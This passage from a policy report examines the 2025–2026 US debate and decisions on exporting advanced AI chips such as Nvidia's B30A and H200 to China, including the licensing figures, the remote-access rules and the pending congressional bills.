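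Huang's interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, replied that there is no threshold beyond which more compute stops helping. He said a country with more compute can reach a dangerous capability first and use the time to repair its own software. It can also run many more copies of a model, and a million automated hackers are more dangerous than a thousand. Huang agreed that the United States should be first and have more compute, but he thought it could do that and still sell to China.

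Tarun Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, starts from many of the same facts as Huang in his Senate testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*. China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States, and has a large pool of AI talent. Huang concludes that these strengths make up for weaker chips, but Chhabra argues that chips are the one important resource China lacks, so the United States should not supply them.

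Heim thought that selling the chips would do little lasting harm if AI did not become decisive within five or six years, because chips improve so fast that current ones would hardly matter by then. He opposed the sales because he thought AI would probably be a big deal within three or four years, though he was unsure how big, and he saw little long-term benefit to offset that risk.

Chinese and American models are closer in quality than the compute figures suggest. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best downloadable model, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind, although Amazon has far more compute than most Chinese labs. The three-month gap is much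 smaller than critics of the sales might have expected, and it is evidence against a simple link between a country's compute and the quality of its models. But benchmarks do not measure how many users or AI agents a country can serve, and Raschka's comparison leaves out models that American labs have not released.

None of this evidence isolates the effect of export controls. Chinese labs have used Nvidia chips bought before the rules tightened, smuggled in or rented abroad. According to Chhabra, they have also trained models to imitate the output of American ones, which lets them benefit from American compute. Beijing discouraged purchases of Nvidia chips, so Chinese policy as well as American policy helped Huawei win its customers in 2026. Kimi's short lag could mean that compute matters less than the critics think, or that Chinese labs would have caught up completely with unrestricted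 access to Blackwell chips. Horinger's small size shows that China is short of good chips, but not whether American sales would have slowed Huawei down.

### Objections in Congress

Moolenaar said in October 2025 that selling China Nvidia's most advanced AI chip would be like "handing Iran weapons-grade uranium", according to a Reuters report carried by StratNews Global, *US Experts Oppose Nvidia Chip Sales To China*. He wanted the chips to go to American companies instead. In his December letter, he stressed total compute, as the Institute for Progress had, and cited findings that key components of Huawei's 910C came from Taiwan and South Korea, so the chip was weak evidence of what China could make alone.

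Democratic senators objected more to bargaining over export controls. In Senate Democrats' *Letter to POTUS re PRC Trade Negotiations* (2025), sent on 29 October, the day before Trump met Xi, Chuck Schumer and 11 colleagues criticised the July decision to allow H20 sales and wrote that export controls "must not be on the negotiating table". McGuire similarly complained that selling the B30A would mean trading the United States' most advanced technology for soybean purchases. Most Republicans avoided criticising the president in public, but Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) reported growing unease in private after he approved H200 sales.

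In reply to the October criticism, Nvidia said that China "has more than enough domestic chips for all of its military applications" and no reason to use American ones. Alperovitch thought that sales would help the Chinese military directly. Its agencies cannot put classified data on rented chips in Malaysia, he said, but they could take over chips that private companies had installed in China. He also objected that US government agencies were short of chips. Nvidia's claim is hard to test from public sources. The military might need only a small share of China's chips, so a national shortage does not prove that the military lacks them.

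A compromise would be to limit how many chips China gets. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, propose selling only chips that match what Chinese companies can already make in commercial quantities, with a cap that keeps the US compute advantage at around 8 or 9 to 1. Moolenaar has proposed a stricter minimum of 10 to 1. Either rule would let Nvidia keep some Chinese customers while limiting China's total compute. But the ratio is hard to measure. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output alone differed by a factor of four, and an error could let a year's worth of chips through before anyone noticed.

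### Anthropic and the commercial interests

Anthropic was the most outspoken AI developer on the issue. Chhabra told senators on 2 December 2025 that the administration had taken "a critical step forward" by ruling out exports of Blackwell-class chips. He urged it to refuse exports of the H200 as well, which Trump approved six days later. He warned that relaxing the controls could come to look as mistaken as admitting China to the World Trade Organization. He also rejected the "addiction" argument, saying that China's leaders want other countries to depend on China and will buy American technology only until they can replace it.

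The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was blunter at Davos in January 2026, saying that H200 sales were "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). When Patel put a version of this comparison to Huang in April, Huang called it "lunacy" and called a comparison with enriched uranium "a lousy analogy". Both comparisons leave out the ordinary commercial uses of most AI chips. Huang would prefer to prevent misuse by having American and Chinese researchers agree on what AI should not do, but he conceded that there was "no guarantee either way".

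In September 2026 Anthropic left the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade group whose members include Nvidia, Google and OpenAI. ITI had asked Congress to drop three export-control bills that Anthropic supported, according to Axios' *Scoop*. The group said its members broadly agreed that the bills would "undermine the American tech stack".

Nvidia has a commercial interest in selling. Huang said in October 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero (Ma, 2025, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*). He blames US policy, although Beijing was also discouraging purchases. Alperovitch suggested that Nvidia also needs new markets because its largest American customers are designing their own chips.

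Anthropic has a commercial interest too, because selling chips to China helps chipmakers but gives American AI companies stronger competitors, as Miller noted. Heim thought Anthropic was also freer to speak than most of its rivals because it was moving some of its work to Google's and Amazon's chips. He said people at several AI companies had told him they avoided disagreeing with Huang in public because they relied on Nvidia. Nvidia has since invested in the best-known AI developer in each camp, with $10 billion in Anthropic and $30 billion in OpenAI, according to *Jensen Huang*, a summary of the April interview. Nvidia would therefore share in Anthropic's gains from weaker Chinese competition, though its investment is small compared with the $50 billion a year that Huang thought the Chinese market could be worth.

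## What the administration decided, from October 2025 to December 2026

The B30A already needed an export licence, so the administration could refuse to allow its sale without issuing a rule or publishing a decision. The public record of the refusal consists of a few remarks by Trump and his press secretary, and the explanation for it comes from unnamed officials.

### The refusal of the B30A

On 29 October 2025, while travelling to South Korea, Trump told reporters he might talk to Xi Jinping about Blackwell. After the two presidents met in Busan the next day, Trump said they had discussed chips, but not whether he would approve sales of Blackwell. According to Bloomberg's *Trump Says Nvidia Chip Talks With Xi Didn’t Cover Blackwell* (2025), he added that Nvidia would continue its own conversations with Beijing.

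A few days later the Wall Street Journal reported why Trump had left the subject out. *Trump officials torpedoed Nvidia's push to export AI chips to China* (Wei, Ramkumar and Whelan, 2025) cited unnamed current and former officials, who said Trump had wanted to discuss Jensen Huang's request. Before the meeting, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and others told him that the sales would threaten national security by strengthening China's AI data centres. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who were leading the trade talks, also opposed the sales. The United States was already preparing other concessions to get exports of rare-earth magnets, and Trump dropped the chips from the agenda.

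Lutnick's opposition is a little surprising because he had defended the H20 sales in July. He may have thought, like David Sacks, that a weak chip was enough to keep Chinese customers.

The Journal's account fits what Trump said in public before and after the meeting. But people who opposed the sales had a reason to credit the advisers, and the account doesn't show how much Xi wanted the chips.

Trump's statements then became firmer. In a CBS interview broadcast on 2 November, he said of the most advanced chips that "we will not let anybody have them other than the United States". Read literally, that would have ended sales to allies as well, including the more than 260,000 Blackwell chips that Nvidia had just announced plans to supply to South Korea. Two days later his press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said more narrowly that the administration was not interested in selling Blackwell to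 China "at this time".

Neither statement settled whether Nvidia could sell the B30A to China, because in August Trump had distinguished between the flagship Blackwell and a reduced version. The Information reported in early November that the White House had told federal agencies it would not allow the B30A either. A White House official confirmed the ban, according to The Decoder. The same report cited sources who thought Beijing might let companies import the B30A, despite its campaign against Nvidia's chips, because the chip would speed up training.

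### The H200 approval

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the government received 25%. He excluded Blackwell and its successor, Rubin, and said AMD and Intel would get similar terms.

BIS put the decision into its regulations in January 2026. Sellers who meet extra security requirements now get "case-by-case consideration rather than a presumption of denial", according to the Commerce Department's summary quoted in J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). The rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 TB/s.

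| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Eligible for case-by-case review |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | about 15,800 | 4.8 TB/s | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6.0 TB/s | Yes, just |
| B30A (reported) | about 30,000 | 4.0 TB/s | No, TPP too high |
| B300 | about 60,000 | 8.0 TB/s | No, both too high |

The seller must show that the chip is on sale in the United States and that Chinese orders will not delay American ones. For each product, the total processing power it ships to China may not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers. The buyer must have procedures to prevent military use and unauthorised remote access. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they go to China.

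The testing requirement brings chips made in Taiwan into the United States, where the government can collect its 25% as an import tariff. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so a tariff is probably easier to defend in court than the earlier 15% arrangement for the H20.

Trump publicly justified treating the two chips differently by their generation. The H200's Hopper generation was no longer Nvidia's best, while the B30A would have given China the current technology. The H200 also has only about half the B30A's TPP.

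But that comparison uses the B30A's 4-bit speed. Calculated from the 16-bit speed that Blablová and Rahman list for the B300, the B30A's TPP would be about 20,000, only a quarter higher than the H200's. That would be under the new limit of 21,000, but the rules count a chip's highest TPP. The H200 also has 20% more memory bandwidth, so it may well be better for inference limited by memory speed. The administration had refused the B30A and then approved a chip that was not much slower for training at the precision most companies were using in 2025.

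Critics instead compared the H200 with the H20 and said it was about six times as powerful. Its TPP is 6.7 times as high. The comparison with Huawei's 910C seems more important. The H20 had a fifth of the 910C's TPP, so Washington was letting Nvidia sell China a chip that was worse in processing speed than what Huawei could offer. The H200 is about 1.3 times as fast as the 910C on paper and has 50% more memory bandwidth, so supporters could no longer say that Nvidia was offering only a chip inferior to the domestic one.

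### Many licences, few deliveries

Beijing limited the effect of the approval. In January 2026 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that Chinese customs officials had told their agents not to let H200s into the country. Later that month, its sources said Beijing had agreed to a first batch of several hundred thousand chips, mostly for a few large internet companies. Beijing therefore seems to have wanted to control who bought the chips, and how many, more than to ban them completely.

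Blackwell chips remained barred after Trump and Xi's summit in May. Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that by mid-July Washington had licensed more H200 buyers, but deliveries were still negligible. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that month that shipments had begun but there had been "very few".

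According to *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three people told The Information that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. This suggests that he was not delaying them.

The size of the programme became public on 19 November 2026, when Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records that the government normally keeps confidential. J News Network, citing a BIS summary dated 11 May, reports that companies had applied to sell 3,444,160 chips since December and that the bureau had approved 879,868 of them across 21 applications. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) gives the same totals in rounded form. The approvals covered Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X.

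The approved sales included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. Nvidia had asked to sell Tencent 445,000 H200s in a single application, filed 11 days after Trump's announcement. All four buyers are on the Pentagon's list of companies it says have Chinese military backing, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). The listing does not prohibit chip exports, but approving sales to listed companies is in tension with a rule meant to keep the chips away from the military. The committee also said Nvidia's applications named some companies that might be fronts for smuggling. It based this on public reports about the risk of diversion, which are weaker evidence than a finding that any of the companies had smuggled chips.

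The Institute for Progress formula gives a sense of how much the licences could have mattered. Suppose that all 879,868 chips were H200s, the slower of the two models. They would equal about 232,000 B300s, more than the 167,000 that the Institute expected China to make for itself in 2026. Without smuggling, and with supply able to expand, the US lead would be:

$$\frac{0.75 \times 6.89}{0.167 + 0.232} \approx 13$$

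The approved chips would therefore have cut the modelled lead from 31x to at most 13x, and to about 11x if all of them had been MI325Xs. If BIS had approved every application and the companies had delivered every chip, the lead would have fallen below 5x, close to the 4.0x the Institute calculated for B30A sales equal to 26% of Nvidia's planned output. Enough H200s would have had nearly the same effect as the B30As that the administration refused to allow. The applications also make the Institute's assumptions about Chinese demand look less extreme, although sellers may have asked for more than they expected to get.

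As far as the evidence shows, few of the approved chips were shipped. The decision records mark the licences "Approved, not shipped". The BIS summary dates from May, so it does not rule out large deliveries over the summer, but Kessler's testimony covers part of that period. Nvidia said in November that the licences came with "strict conditions and limited volumes" and that it had since stopped shipping H200s to China.

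ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years* (2026) links the halt to Beijing's import restrictions. American politics may also have contributed, because Congress was investigating Nvidia by then. According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips there in its latest quarter.

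### Chips outside China

A Chinese company that could buy full-strength Blackwell chips for a subsidiary in Singapore or Malaysia would have had little need for the B30A. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance that such sales require a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the subsidiary is. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes an 18-month gap in enforcement during which Chinese companies may have bought Blackwell chips abroad without licences. Trump administration officials disputed whether there had been a gap.

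A likely source of the confusion is the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025 and which rewrote chip licensing worldwide. That May, the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule, but it left the text in the regulations until November 2026. Exporters could have been unsure which requirement applied in the meantime. BIS later described the licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies as an existing control, which supports the officials' reading of the law but doesn't show whether anyone had been enforcing it.

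The guidance still allowed Chinese companies to rent chips that someone else owned. BIS addressed this in a rule published on 19 November 2026. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to a scandal around Huang. He had not disclosed a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips, and he was briefly out of his job as chief executive that autumn.

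The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a seller to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies a "significant volume" of computing power. Data centres that already rent to them on that scale have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media or products in an online shop. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau considers diversion likely, unless the buyer is an American company that meets reporting requirements.

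This rule could affect more computing power than the H200 licences did. ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies rent about a million H100-equivalents abroad, slightly more than the H200 and MI325X licences would have provided if all the chips had been H200s. The rented chips are also already in use, unlike the licensed ones. The rule's effect depends largely on how BIS handles applications, which it will review case by case. The exemption may also be hard to enforce, since a company can use the same chips to recommend videos and to train a language model.

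### Congress and the position in December 2026

Congress had tried to limit chip sales by law in 2025. The GAIN AI Act, sponsored by the Republican senator Jim Banks, would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China. The Senate put it in its version of the annual defence bill, but negotiators removed it in December, after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support.

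Banks returned in 2026 with the AI OVERWATCH Act, and in July he got it into the Senate's next defence bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Faisal writes that the act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Congress could use that second power to block H200 sales. The act also covers Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad, so it would give part of the November rule a firmer legal basis.

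Two other bills are attached to the same package. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls. If McGuire is right that Huawei's main problem is manufacturing, the MATCH Act may do more to limit Chinese compute in the long run than another ban on Nvidia chips. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains when they entered the defence bill.

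On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time, according to Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval the negotiators needed. The same day his committee questioned Huang, who conceded that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China but said the company had followed the export rules. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the committee also authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. In his opening statement, Scott was as concerned about remote access from Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand as about smuggling (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

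Trump has not allowed Blackwell sales to China but has left open the possibility of allowing them later. In Shenzhen in November 2026 he told Fox News that in two or three years he would tell Nvidia, "You can now sell Blackwells because they'll have something else". At the end of the month he ruled out letting China have them, according to Times of Oman's *Trump praises Nvidia CEO Huang, rules out China getting Blackwell chips* (2026). The two remarks are compatible if he meant that China must wait until Blackwell is out of date, which was also his reasoning for the H200.

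An 18-month ban starting at the end of 2026 would expire in mid-2028, several months before the earliest date Trump mentioned. Unless Congress extended it, the ban would mostly hold him to a policy he already has. The power to block individual licences could matter more, because the administration approved nearly 880,000 chips before the public knew the total. On 4 December the final text of the defence bill was still unpublished, though Bloomberg expected it within days. Congress has passed the annual bill every year for more than half a century.
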